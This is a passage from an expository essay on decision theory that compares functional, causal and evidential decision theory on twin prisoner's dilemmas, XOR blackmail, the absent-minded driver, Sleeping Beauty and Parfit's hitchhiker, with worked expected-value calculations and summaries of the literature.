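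For the twins, G has arrows from the procedure's output to the woman's act and to her twin's act, and from both acts to her payoff. An FDT agent sets the output to "cooperate", follows the arrows, and finds that both twins cooperate and her payoff is 2. Then she sets the output to "defect" and finds that her payoff is 1. A CDT agent could draw the same arrows, but she intervenes on her own act rather than on the output. This cuts the arrow into her act and leaves her twin's act unchanged.

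In the terms used so far, FDT changes the supposition rule, and a wider scope follows from it. The agent varies her twin's choice along with her own because one variable in her model controls both. (The formulas also differ in how they handle x. A CDT agent conditions on what she has seen, while an FDT agent uses it to pick which variable to intervene on. Exact twins see the same things, so the difference doesn't matter yet.)

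A CDT agent will object that defecting dominates. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that dominance depends on what one holds fixed. When she says she would do better by defecting "whatever her twin does", she imagines her act changing while the procedure that produces both acts stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. If she instead holds fixed the dependence between the twins, switching from cooperating to defecting makes her worse off. This is a fair reply to anyone who presents dominance as a neutral argument for CDT, but it doesn't show that the FDT agent holds the right things fixed.

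She also has to imagine something impossible. If her procedure outputs "cooperate" on a certain input, it does so as a matter of logic, so a world in which it outputs "defect" is as impossible as one in which 6288 + 1048 is 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares consider having her imagine using a different procedure instead, but if she replaces only her own, her twin still runs the old one. To keep their choices linked, she has to imagine every copy behaving as if the old procedure had a different output, which is the same impossible supposition. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, notes that FDT's proponents admit they lack a satisfactory account of such suppositions. They also take the graph as given. Nobody has shown how to infer from observation which things subjunctively depend on which, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem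 for FDT.

### A letter about termites

In the twin dilemma FDT and EDT give the same advice, so it can't show whether FDT is a separate theory. XOR blackmail, a problem that Soares and Benja Fallenstein published in 2015, separates them. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He then sends her a letter if exactly one of these holds:

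- she has no termites, and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter
- she has termites, and she will not pay on receiving it

She receives a letter explaining all this and has to decide whether to pay. In logic, XOR means "one or the other but not both".

An EDT agent reasons that if she pays, the letter's truth guarantees that she has no termites, so she loses only $1,000. If she refuses, she certainly has termites and loses $1,000,000. She therefore pays. The tickle defence doesn't help her, because she may already know everything about her own desires and still be in this position.

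A CDT agent holds her credence in termites fixed. Whatever that credence is, paying costs her another $1,000 and does not remove any termites, so she refuses.

An FDT agent works out what follows from each output of her procedure on receiving the letter. Suppose one house in a hundred has termites. If the procedure outputs "pay", the letter comes only to the 99% of houses without termites, and she loses:

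0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $10,990

If it outputs "refuse", the letter comes only to the 1% with termites, and she loses:

0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000

Her output affects in which cases the letter is sent, but not the termites, so she refuses too. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, do a similar calculation but subtract the $1,000 from a payer even when no letter arrives, which makes the gap $1,000 instead of $990 and doesn't change the verdict.

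The CDT and FDT agents still disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose each has termites, gets the letter and refuses. The CDT agent says that if she had paid, she would still have had the letter and the termites, and would have lost $1,001,000. That would mean the infallible predictor had made a mistake. The FDT agent says that if she had paid, the letter would never have come.

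The case is a strong argument against EDT as usually stated, since anyone who can predict such an agent can charge her for good news. But the argument works only because she updates on the letter. If an EDT agent were asked beforehand whether she would rather be a person who pays, she would get the same figures as the FDT agent, $10,990 and $10,000, and choose to refuse. So XOR blackmail may be an argument against evidential reasoning in general, or only against evidential reasoning after updating on the letter.

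### What counts as the same procedure

For exact copies the question doesn't arise, but most pairs of agents are less alike. Suppose an FDT agent gives probability s to the hypothesis that the other player runs her procedure, and otherwise thinks the other's choice has nothing to do with hers. If r is the chance that such an unrelated player cooperates, her options are worth:

- cooperate: 2s + 2(1 − s)r
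- defect: 1 + 2(1 − s)r

She cooperates when s is above one half, whatever r is. (If r is one half, this is the same threshold as before, because the two players then match with probability s + (1 − s)/2, which is 3/4 when s is one half.)

The calculation treats sameness as all or nothing. Suppose one twin wears a blue hat and the other a red one, and each sees her own hat. Read literally, the formula has each of them intervene on a different variable, because x is "blue" for one and "red" for the other, and a function can have different outputs on different inputs. The hats obviously shouldn't matter, but the agent gets that result only if her graph already links the two outputs, and the formula doesn't specify when to draw the link. Levinstein and Soares want a decent but imperfect approximation of an agent to vary with her as well, but acknowledge that there is no full theory of when two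 algorithms are similar enough.

They allow the dependence to arise in many ways. In one of their examples, Death predicts where a traveller will be by consulting an appointment book. They argue that if the book is reliable, its contents depend on her procedure, even though Death knows nothing about how she thinks. But they have an FDT agent take both boxes when a Newcomb predictor goes only by eye colour. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that this concedes too much. In his example, a predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. He argues that, on the most natural reading of FDT, this correlation is merely statistical, so the agent takes both boxes. He thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this, and that the intuition for taking one box never depended on the predictor's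 method.

That intuition, which some one-boxers do have, isn't a good guide here. Neal's categories showed that people of the same type gain nothing by taking one box when the predictor goes only by type. An FDT agent seems right to distinguish these predictors from ones that model her reasoning.

A more basic objection is that there may be no fact about which function a physical system computes. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing there as here, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then displays its negative, so the two run different algorithms. If people there read the sign the opposite way, the calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks physical processes are all there is, and that the choice between these descriptions is arbitrary.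 An FDT agent might then have to cooperate under one description of her twin and defect under another.

The calculator case is easy to answer because FDT requires only that one output vary with the other, not that the two be identical. If the sum had come to 5, our machine would have shown 5 and the foreign one −5, on either reading of the minus sign. Similarly, a twin whose buttons had swapped labels would still be a twin, so long as the woman knew about the swap.

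The general worry survives because, on most accounts of physical computation, a system counts as computing anything that some mapping from its physical states to computational states permits, and a great many mappings exist. MacAskill points out that part of the American economy might happen to match the FDT algorithm under one of them. An agent who imagined a different output would then also have to imagine a different economy. Nobody would accept that mapping, but a defender of FDT needs a principle that excludes it.

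A commenter on the essay, apparently Abram Demski, replies that other theories face the same indeterminacy. EDT, for example, runs into serious trouble when the agent is a computer program that can prove too much about its own actions. That is true, but this problem doesn't arise with the twins, so here FDT has more left to explain than EDT. An EDT agent facing a twin only needs to know how likely they are to match, and she can estimate that from records without deciding what either of them computes.

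MacAskill also objects to sudden jumps. He imagines a physical process that affects both how people choose and what the predictor's box contains, and that gradually becomes more like a person making a prediction. At some stage the FDT agent switches from taking two boxes to taking one, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much. The switch is harmless if dependence comes in degrees or the agent is unsure about it. Every agent who maximises expected utility changes her act abruptly where two options tie, and near a tie the choice hardly matters. In the example above, the value of cooperating rises smoothly as s passes one half. But if the agent knows exactly when the process begins to compute her function, the value of one-boxing jumps at that point.

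### Controlling what one does not cause

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds the case against CDT most convincing when the twins are deterministic programs with identical inputs. If each has a whiteboard, whatever one twin writes on hers, the other writes too, even if they are light-years apart. If someone offered her ten million dollars to make the boards differ, she would fail whatever she tried. Carlsmith concludes that she controls what her twin writes, although she doesn't cause it, and that she should use this control to get both of them to cooperate.

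He extends the argument to the past. If somebody copies her on Monday and she chooses on Friday, her choice settles what Monday's program was always going to output, and she can check by running a copy that has sat untouched since then. Her choice doesn't change anything about Monday. But in a deterministic world nobody changes the future either, and we still think of the future as partly up to us.

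A defender of CDT can accept everything about the whiteboards and deny that it amounts to control. The program's state on Monday explains what is written on both boards, and either twin could claim to control the other. Carlsmith accepts this symmetry, so this part of the dispute may be about the word "control". His other objection to CDT doesn't depend on that word. A CDT agent who is 99% sure that her twin will defect assigns cooperating an expected value of 0.02, even though she knows that she will get 2 if she cooperates. It is hard to see why anyone should base a choice on an estimate she doesn't believe.

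He doesn't think the copying has to be perfect, but he admits that the intuition weakens when it isn't. Exact twins make the same choice even if they use an arbitrary rule, such as counting the letters in a sentence they have just made up. Two people with slightly different minds would soon diverge if they chose that way, though they might still agree when the payoffs are real and the reasoning is short.

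Soares thinks the air of magic comes from using "you" for a single body. If the same mind exists in two places, he says, no further fact settles which one is you, and it is unsurprising that both bodies move when you do. He also distinguishes the whole person from the algorithm inside her that makes a given decision. Cooperation requires only that the other player contain this algorithm, which is much smaller than a mind and much more common. Two people who recognise the same simple coordination game may do the same calculation and reach the same answer. If they each had to draw a picture to make a child laugh, with a bonus for drawing the same one, they would probably fail to match, because what they draw depends on everything else about them. So in Soares's view one algorithm controls both people, and neither controls the other. A predictor who can't foresee what a person would draw may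 still contain the algorithm she uses to choose between one box and two.

Carlsmith replies that he identifies with his whole self, so the control still feels strange to him, and that the remaining disagreement may only be about how best to talk. But it makes a practical difference, because on Soares's account the scope of a decision can't be a list of people who always decide together. Two agents may share the procedure that settles one choice and none of the procedures that settle the next.

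Two calculations can also share a step without their results varying together. Soares mentions one calculator that checks whether 7 divides 1331, and another that makes the same check while testing whether 1331 is prime. The second reports that 1331 isn't prime, and it would report the same even if the check for 7 had come out differently, because 1331 is 11 × 11 × 11. Similarly, two minds might share a subroutine that rates cooperation highly, but one might overrule it out of spite. A player therefore needs to know whether the shared part determines both players' choices.

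Another proposal, made in reply to Soares, is to draw the boundary around the parties' common knowledge about each other, rather than around an algorithm that each already has. It is often unclear what such an algorithm contains and what it receives as input, and the best place to draw that line depends on whom one hopes to coordinate with. The parties can instead treat their common knowledge as a decision-maker, an "adjudicator", and let its conclusions influence what they do. For the twins with different hats, the adjudicator would know that the hats differ and that the payoffs are symmetrical, and could recommend that both cooperate.

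This approach handles near-copies better than a search for identical code, because people can easily know a few things about each other without running the same program. It still conflicts with CDT, because a CDT agent who expects her twin to obey the adjudicator gets 3 by ignoring it and 2 by obeying. The arrangement works only if each party knows that the others will follow the recommendation, but doesn't treat that as fixed when deciding whether to follow it too.

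### Similarity as something an agent can learn

An agent might also learn from experience how similar other agents are to it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) develop a theory of such agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. In standard reinforcement learning theory, an agent has beliefs about an environment that responds to its acts, but not about its own policy. Their "embedded Bayesian agent" has beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself. It therefore predicts its own acts along with its observations, and its acts can be evidence about other agents.

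A small example shows how similarity enters these beliefs. Suppose the agent gives credence 0.6 to a universe in which the other player runs the same program, and 0.4 to one in which the other player chooses at random. In both universes, it considers itself equally likely to cooperate or defect. If it cooperates, the probability that the other player cooperates is 0.6 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.8. This is above the 3/4 threshold, so cooperating is better, with an expected value of 1.6 against 1.4 for defecting. The agent doesn't have to settle whether the two players compute the same function, because it averages over both hypotheses.

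The paper calls two agents functionally similar when their policies carry information about each other. The agents may share an origin, such as genes or an underlying AI model, or they may have arrived separately at similar solutions to the same task. The paper also argues that an agent should expect some similarity before seeing any evidence of it. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so an agent that gives more credence to simpler universes will expect its own policy to be informative about the rest of the world. The amount of information is always positive, but this is far from enough to guarantee a matching probability above 3/4.

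Classical game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only her own strategy. In the twin dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues define an embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best given the true similarities between the agents. Exact copies can cooperate in this kind of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each policy is best according to the agent's own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about itself and about how its behaviour correlates with that of others.

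The paper proves that embedded Bayesian agents who interact over time converge to within any small margin of a subjective embedded equilibrium, provided each agent's hypotheses include the universe it is actually in. Game theorists call this condition having a grain of truth. It is hard to satisfy because each agent's universe contains other agents who are forming beliefs about that agent. The paper constructs idealised agents that meet this condition and whose hypotheses include every computable universe.

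The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agents will cooperate. Their beliefs have to fit what happens, but two agents who have settled into defecting may never find out whether the other would have cooperated if they had. The agents choose as EDT agents do, so they can cooperate with a twin without a theory of impossible suppositions. But unless something is added to the way they choose, they would presumably also pay the man who writes about termites.

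## The driver who cannot tell two junctions apart

The absent-minded driver is one man who may face the same choice twice in an evening, whereas the twins in the prisoner's dilemma choose at the same time in two rooms. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published the problem in 1997. A man is driving home on a motorway with two junctions. Exiting at the first takes him to a dangerous area (worth 0 to him), exiting at the second takes him home (worth 4), and driving past both means a night in a hotel (worth 1). The junctions look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another, so he can't coordinate with himself along the way. He knows all of this before he sets out.

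### A plan he seems to have reason to abandon

Nothing at a junction tells him which one it is, so any plan he makes must treat them alike. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. He does better by leaving the choice to chance. If he continues with probability p at each junction, his plan is worth

V(p) = (1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero when p is 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of 4/3. A driver with a good memory would exit at the second junction and get 4, three times as much. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) calls this ratio the value of recall.

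The paradox is easiest to see if the driver can't randomise. He then plans to continue at both junctions, which is worth 1. Given this plan, when he reaches a junction, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, so he wants to exit. Yet his preferences haven't changed, and he has learned nothing, since he always knew he would reach a junction. If he acts on this argument, he exits at the first junction and gets 0.

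The argument relies on an estimate of where he is and on an assumption about what he does at the other junction. Decision theorists disagree about both.

### Where the driver thinks he is

A self-locating credence is a degree of belief about when or where one is in a known world, or which copy one is. The driver could know every turn he will take and still not know which junction he is at.

Philosophers usually discuss such credences through the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga popularized in 2000. Experimenters put a woman to sleep on Sunday, toss a fair coin, and wake her on Monday. If the coin landed tails, they then erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be? Thirders answer 1/3, because if the experiment were run many times, one awakening in three would follow heads. Halvers answer 1/2, because she knew on Sunday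 that she would wake up and has learned nothing since.

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) explains why the dispute lasts. It seems right that Sleeping Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes, and that it should also be 1/2 if someone then tells her it is Monday. But she can't hold both credences if she updates in the standard way. A halver who learns that it is Monday rules out one of the two tails awakenings, so her credence in heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A thirder's credence rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so she has the credence that seems right after learning it is Monday, but not the one that seems right on waking.

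Both answers extend to other problems in which people forget. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, define them as follows:

- thirder rule: the credence of being at a particular decision point is the probability of reaching it, divided by the expected number of such points the agent reaches
- halver rule: the credence in a particular course of events that includes the choice is its probability, divided by the probability of facing the choice at all

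A halver who also wants to know where she is in a course of events divides her credence evenly among its decision points. (This is "double" halving. If she learns that it is Monday, she applies the rule again from the beginning and still gets 1/2 for heads, so she doesn't update in the standard way.)

If the driver follows his best plan, he reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so he expects to reach 5/3 junctions per trip. As a thirder, he gives credence 1 ÷ 5/3 = 3/5 to being at the first junction. As a halver, he gives credence 1/3 to being on a trip that ends at the first junction, and splits the remaining 2/3 evenly between the two junctions of a longer trip. His credence that he is at the first junction is then 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

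### One choice varied, or both

A CDT agent at a junction holds fixed what he does at the other one, because his present choice doesn't cause it. He assumes that he continues there with probability 2/3, as planned. With thirder credences, his options are worth:

- continue now: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6
- exit now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

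Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry gave much this reply to the paradox in 1997. They pointed out that the driver controls only what he does at the junction where he is, but knows that the same reasoning applies at the other. A decision is therefore right only if it is best given that he makes the same decision at the other junction. Always continuing fails this test, because exiting once would be worth 2 on average. Always exiting also fails, because a driver with that plan must be at the first junction, and by continuing once he would reach the second, exit there and get home. With these payoffs, only the plan of continuing with probability 2/3 passes, so the best plan made in advance is also the one he is willing to follow at the junctions.

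This removes the conflict but gives him only a weak reason to follow the plan. He is indifferent at the junction because, by his own calculation, exiting for certain is as good as randomising in the proportion the plan requires.

An EDT agent takes his present choice as evidence about what he does at the other junction, because he is in the same state of mind at both. Whatever probability of continuing he considers, he imagines using it twice. Suppose he keeps the thirder credence of 3/5. From the first junction a plan is worth 4p − 3p², and from the second it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p, so he maximises

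3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

This expected payoff is 1.8 when p, the probability of continuing, is 1/3, its highest value, compared with 1.6 when p is 2/3. He therefore abandons the plan that was best when he set out. If he continued with probability 1/3, he would reach the second junction less often, and his credence that he is at the first would rise to 3/4. The best probability would then appear to be 1/2, and he would have to revise again. He eventually settles on 4/9, a plan worth only 1.19 when he sets out.

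Arguably, an EDT agent should let his credence about which junction he is at vary with his choice from the start, since how readily he continues is evidence about how often he gets to the second junction. He then continues with a probability of about 0.53, which is worth 1.28. This is still less than 4/3 because he counts long trips twice. The thirder rule already gives more weight to trips that pass two junctions, and he also imagines changing what he does at both.

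The halver rule removes the double counting. Every trip includes at least one junction, so reaching a junction rules out no trips, and each trip keeps its initial probability. An EDT agent who averages over trips gets 4p − 3p² again and keeps the plan of 2/3, provided he lets the probabilities of the trips vary with p. If he instead fixed his credence that he is at the first junction at 2/3 and used it in place of 3/5 above, he would change his plan to 5/12.

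CDT has the opposite problem with the halver rule. If the driver plans to continue with probability 2/3, and his credence that he is at the first junction is also 2/3, then continuing is worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so a CDT agent wants to continue for certain. The table gives the probability of continuing that each combination settles on, and what that plan is worth at the start.

| | Thirder credences | Halver credences |
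|---|---|---|
| CDT | 2/3, worth 1.33 | 0.74, worth 1.32 |
| EDT | 0.53, worth 1.28 | 2/3, worth 1.33 |

A general result in Tewolde and colleagues' 2023 paper explains why CDT goes with the thirder rule. Suppose the driver makes himself very slightly more likely to continue at both junctions. The chance that this changes his choice at both on the same trip is negligible, so he can add up the effects of changing one choice at a time, weighted by how often he reaches each junction. A CDT agent with thirder credences does the same calculation. For the driver, continuing is worth (4 − 6p)/(1 + p) more than exiting. Multiplying this by 1 + p, the number of junctions he expects to reach, gives 4 − 6p, the slope of V. The slope is zero at the best plan, so a CDT agent is indifferent between continuing and exiting.

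### "CDT=EDT=UDT" and its correction

UDT also recommends continuing with probability 2/3, because a UDT agent evaluates his response to a junction using the credences he held before he reached one. CDT, EDT and UDT usually give different recommendations, but here they recommend the same plan if CDT and EDT are each paired with a suitable rule for self-locating credence. This agreement led to the slogan "CDT=EDT=UDT" in online discussions of decision theory.

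Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, objected by changing the payoffs. Suppose exiting at the first junction is worth 1, exiting at the second is worth 0, and never exiting is worth 2. The driver should obviously always continue. But suppose he plans always to exit. Then he must be at the first junction, and a CDT agent reasons that if he continued now, he would still exit at the second and get 0. Exiting now gives him 1, so he exits. He gets 1 instead of 2 because he can't consider changing his choice at both junctions together.

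An EDT agent imagines continuing at both junctions, sees that this is worth 2, and continues. So does a UDT agent.

With these payoffs, a CDT agent accepts even the worst available plan. A plan is worth 1 − p + 2p², which is lowest when p is 1/4, at 0.875. A thirder who follows this plan has credence 4/5 that he is at the first junction, and continuing and exiting are both worth 0.8 to him. He has no reason to change the plan, because the slope of its value is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

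Wei Dai, the slogan's author, accepted the correction and ranked the theories by how well they let an agent coordinate with himself. CDT with thirder credences doesn't coordinate even selves who have made the same observation. EDT with halver credences does, but it can't coordinate selves who have made different observations. UDT, at least in its later version, is better suited to that. The best plan passes each theory's test, but some bad plans also pass CDT's.

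### How bad a stable plan can be

Game theorists have since worked out how these tests are related in general by treating a forgetful person as a team of selves and asking which plans no self wants to leave. A plan is a CDT equilibrium if no self would gain by acting differently just once, and an EDT equilibrium if the person would not gain by acting differently at every decision point that looks the same to her. Tewolde and colleagues' 2023 paper gives a new proof of a result that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer presented the year before, building on Piccione and Rubinstein's work: every optimal plan is an EDT equilibrium with halver credences, and every such equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium with thirder credences. Neither converse holds.

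Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a longer road in *Imperfect-Recall Games* to show how CDT and EDT differ. It has three junctions, and the driver gets 6 for exiting at the third and 0 otherwise. If he always exits, continuing once only takes him to the second junction, where he exits and still gets 0, so always exiting is a CDT equilibrium. It isn't an EDT equilibrium, because continuing with probability 1/2 at every junction would give him an expected payoff of 0.75. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at every junction, for an expected payoff of about 0.89.

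If all the decision points look the same, every EDT equilibrium is optimal, so an EDT agent with halver credences finds the best plan for any version of the driver's problem. But an agent whose decision points look different can still settle on a worse plan. In another example from the 2024 paper, a player chooses left or right, forgets what she chose, and then chooses again, knowing each time which of the two choices she is making. She gets 2 if she goes right both times, 1 if she goes left both times, and 0 otherwise. If each self expects the other to go left, each does best by going left, so going left both times is an equilibrium under both theories. This holds even if the 2 is replaced with a million, so an equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan.

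Berker and colleagues show that in games where each self could secure a decent share of the best result by doing its part of a good plan, whatever the others did, every EDT equilibrium achieves at least a certain fraction of the optimum. They also found that better memory can add bad equilibria. In one of their examples, a forgetful player's only equilibrium is the best plan, which is worth 1. When she remembers everything, there is a second equilibrium worth almost nothing, in which she avoids a good option because she expects to play badly after taking it. Since she never takes it, neither test makes her reconsider how she would play afterwards. Berker and colleagues rule out such plans by requiring sensible behaviour at points she could have reached but doesn't.

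One argument for CDT equilibria is that they are probably easier to find than optimal plans. An agent can look for an equilibrium by adjusting her plan in small steps as long as its value rises, whereas finding an optimal plan is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this supports using CDT equilibria for some purposes. It may for an agent with limited time to calculate, but it gives the driver no reason to accept 1 when he can easily see how to get 2.

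### Counting predictions as places to be

The driver's problem has no predictor, but it offers a way to bring CDT closer to one-boxing. Neal's woman, a CDT agent, took one box because she might have been the predictor's simulation. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) extend this idea. They suggest that an agent should perhaps treat a prediction as somewhere she might be even if the predictor doesn't simulate her. A prediction that always matches her act behaves as a copy of her would, and that may be enough to justify treating it this way.

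One of their examples is a Newcomb predictor who fills the opaque box with probability 75% if she takes one box and 25% if she takes both. Judged in advance, taking one box is worth $750,000 and taking both is worth $251,000. The paper represents this predictor as tossing a coin. On heads he fills the box at random, and on tails he simulates the woman and fills it if the simulation takes one box. There is one chooser after heads and there are two after tails, just as in Sleeping Beauty. By the thirder rule, her credence of being the simulation is 1/3. For a CDT agent who wants the real woman to be rich, taking one box rather than both gains

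1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000 ≈ $332,667

The expected number of choosers is 1.5, and multiplying by that gives $499,000, which is the difference between the two plans.

Other kinds of dependence need more elaborate models. Dorothea is playing a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who is more indecisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she thinks Theodora will cooperate with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would behave this way if she simulated Dorothea three times, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise did the opposite. Theodora also takes a drug that makes her forget, and chooses twice. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea's credence that she is the real one is 1/7.

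Cooper and colleagues prove that an exact model of this kind exists when the formula for the dependence is a suitable polynomial. If the dependence is merely continuous, a series of models can approximate it as closely as one likes. If it is differentiable (has a well-defined slope everywhere), they can also assign the credences directly, and a CDT agent always accepts the best plan, though it may accept others too. The driver's problem is a special case of theirs, in which a CDT agent still accepts always exiting when the payoffs are 1, 0 and 2.

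The method breaks down when a small change in the woman's probability of taking one box can abruptly change what the predictor does. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if that probability is at least 1/2. Her best plan is to take one box with probability exactly 1/2, which is worth $1,000,500. A CDT agent would accept this plan only if she were indifferent between her options, which requires her credence that she is the prediction to be 1/1,001. That figure comes from the sizes of the prizes, which are no evidence about whether she is the prediction. Cooper and colleagues conclude that for some problems of this kind no reasonable rule for self-locating credence will work.

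Even where the method succeeds, its results depend mostly on the dependence functions, which describe what the agent's plan is evidence for. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their "best plan" is best in EDT's sense. If the predictor had based its prediction on the woman's DNA at birth, a CDT agent planning at any later time would still choose to take both boxes. If someone described Susan's lesion by a dependence function, the same method would presumably make her uncertain whether she was the lesion, and lead her to give up smoking. A causal theorist who adopts this method therefore still needs a principle for deciding which correlations count as places where she might be.

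### Linking decisions instead of assigning credences

Armstrong wants to avoid self-locating credences altogether. He adds a bet to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Each time the woman wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose she cares about her total winnings. A CDT agent with thirder credences values a coupon at 2/3 of a pound, so she pays up to about 67p. An EDT agent with halver credences assumes that if the coin landed tails she will buy twice. At a price of x pounds, she expects

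½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

and she also pays up to 67p. Someone who watched them both buy could not tell what either believed about the coin.

The other combinations go wrong, as they did for the driver. An EDT agent with thirder credences counts the second coupon twice, so she pays up to 80p. At 75p she buys and loses an average of 12.5p each time she takes part. A CDT agent with halver credences pays at most 50p and misses profitable purchases.

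Armstrong's anthropic decision theory uses only the ordinary probability of the coin toss, what the agent values, and how her decisions are connected. A linking restricts which combinations of decisions two agents can reach, and it is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. The Monday and Tuesday selves reason alike, so if both believe they will decide alike, they will. Believing they will decide in opposite ways is not self-confirming, because they would still reason alike and make the same decision. An agent who follows the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, and then maximises expected utility assuming the linking holds.

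The most she will pay then depends on what she cares about. If she wants the largest total, she buys below 67p, as calculated above. If she cares about the average winnings of her waking selves, tails is worth 1 − x however many times she buys, and she pays only up to 50p. People who argue about 1/3 and 1/2 might therefore disagree about how to add up gains across selves. The driver doesn't face this question, because his selves share a single payoff at the end of the trip. He links his two choices, which gives him an expected payoff of 4p − 3p², and maximizes it by continuing with probability p = 2/3.

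Selfish agents are harder to deal with. Armstrong considers a version in which nobody sleeps, and the coin determines whether the experimenters create one person or two identical ones. If each person cares only about her own body, she pays up to 67p. If she also counts the person who would exist after heads as herself, because that person would have the same mind, she pays up to 50p. He concludes that selfishness isn't a stable concept in such cases.

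A causal theorist can object that linking covertly brings in EDT. Armstrong anticipates this objection and answers that even causal theorists would want other people, and their own future copies, to decide this way. That is a good reason to set up a linking in advance, but it doesn't show that a self who has already woken, and who cares only about herself, should honour it. He presents the theory as a practical way to secure certain gains, not as the ideal decision theory.

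Armstrong extends his theory to agents who aren't quite identical. Suppose each waking self has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at 5p more. The selves can still safely assume that they will decide alike when the price is below 67p or above 72p. Between those prices, the assumption isn't self-confirming, because a self who relied on it might buy when the other would not. Agents who differ more than this may also disagree about who should get most of the benefit from cooperating. The theory then needs a rule for dividing the gains, which Armstrong doesn't supply.

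## Parfit's hitchhiker and the later self who must pay

In Parfit's hitchhiker, unlike the absent-minded driver, the earlier and later selves know different things when they choose, and what the later self knows seems to remove her reason to do what the earlier self needs. A traveller is dying of thirst in a desert when a man drives up. He will take her to town only if she is going to pay him $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive, because he doesn't want to have to sue her. He reads faces extremely well, so he can tell whether she will pay. She is selfish and doesn't care about keeping promises.

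The case is named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, who used a similar story to ask whether people do best by never doing what they believe will be worse for them. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out that the driver has ordinary motives, unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem.

### Why the traveller refuses, and dies

Suppose she values her life at $1,000,000. Once she is in town, she is safe whatever she does, so refusing leaves her with $1,000,000 and paying leaves her with $999,000. A CDT agent refuses because paying now can't cause an earlier rescue. An EDT agent refuses because she can already see that she is in town, so paying would give her no further evidence that she is rescued. Either agent can work this out in the desert, so when the driver asks whether she will pay, she can't honestly say yes, and he drives off without her.

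Before the driver has looked at her, the comparison comes out the other way. If he judges payers and refusers correctly with probability R, the two things she might do in town are worth:

- pay: R × 999,000
- refuse: (1 − R) × 1,000,000

At 90% accuracy, the expected value is $899,100 for paying and $100,000 for refusing, and paying is better whenever the accuracy R is above about 0.50025. An EDT agent in the desert would be very glad to learn that she was going to pay. But she can't choose whether to pay until she gets to town, and by then she knows that the driver rescued her.

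Timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, has her ask in town what would have happened if her procedure's output for this situation had been "refuse". The driver would have seen it in her face and she would have died, so she pays. A UDT agent pays because the best policy, judged before she knows whether she will get a lift, is to pay if she finds herself in town. Seeing the town doesn't change which policy was best. Both of them survive, although the first has to suppose, while standing in town, that she never got there. (The same oddity arises when the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent.)

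How the traveller would respond to seeing the town affects whether she ever sees it, unlike the umbrella case, where what the walker would do under one sky made no difference under the other.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute travellers

Suppose the driver also carries a bond. Signing it costs $200 and makes refusing in town more expensive than paying. The traveller now has a decision tree with two choices. In the desert she can sign the bond or trust herself to pay, and if she trusts herself and reaches town, she can pay or refuse. The table shows the outcomes of three well-known methods for working through the tree, assuming that the driver always predicts her correctly and that, once in town, she would prefer to keep her money.

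| Approach | What she does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Assumes she can follow any path, plans to pay and doesn't sign. The driver sees that she would change her mind. | $0 |
| Sophisticated | Predicts that she would refuse, so she signs. | $998,800 |
| Resolute | Plans to pay, doesn't sign, and pays because that was the plan. | $999,000 |

The economist Robert Strotz described the sophisticated approach in 1956, and the philosopher Edward McClennen defended the resolute one in 1990. Without a binding commitment to pay, a sophisticated traveller foresees her own death but cannot prevent it.

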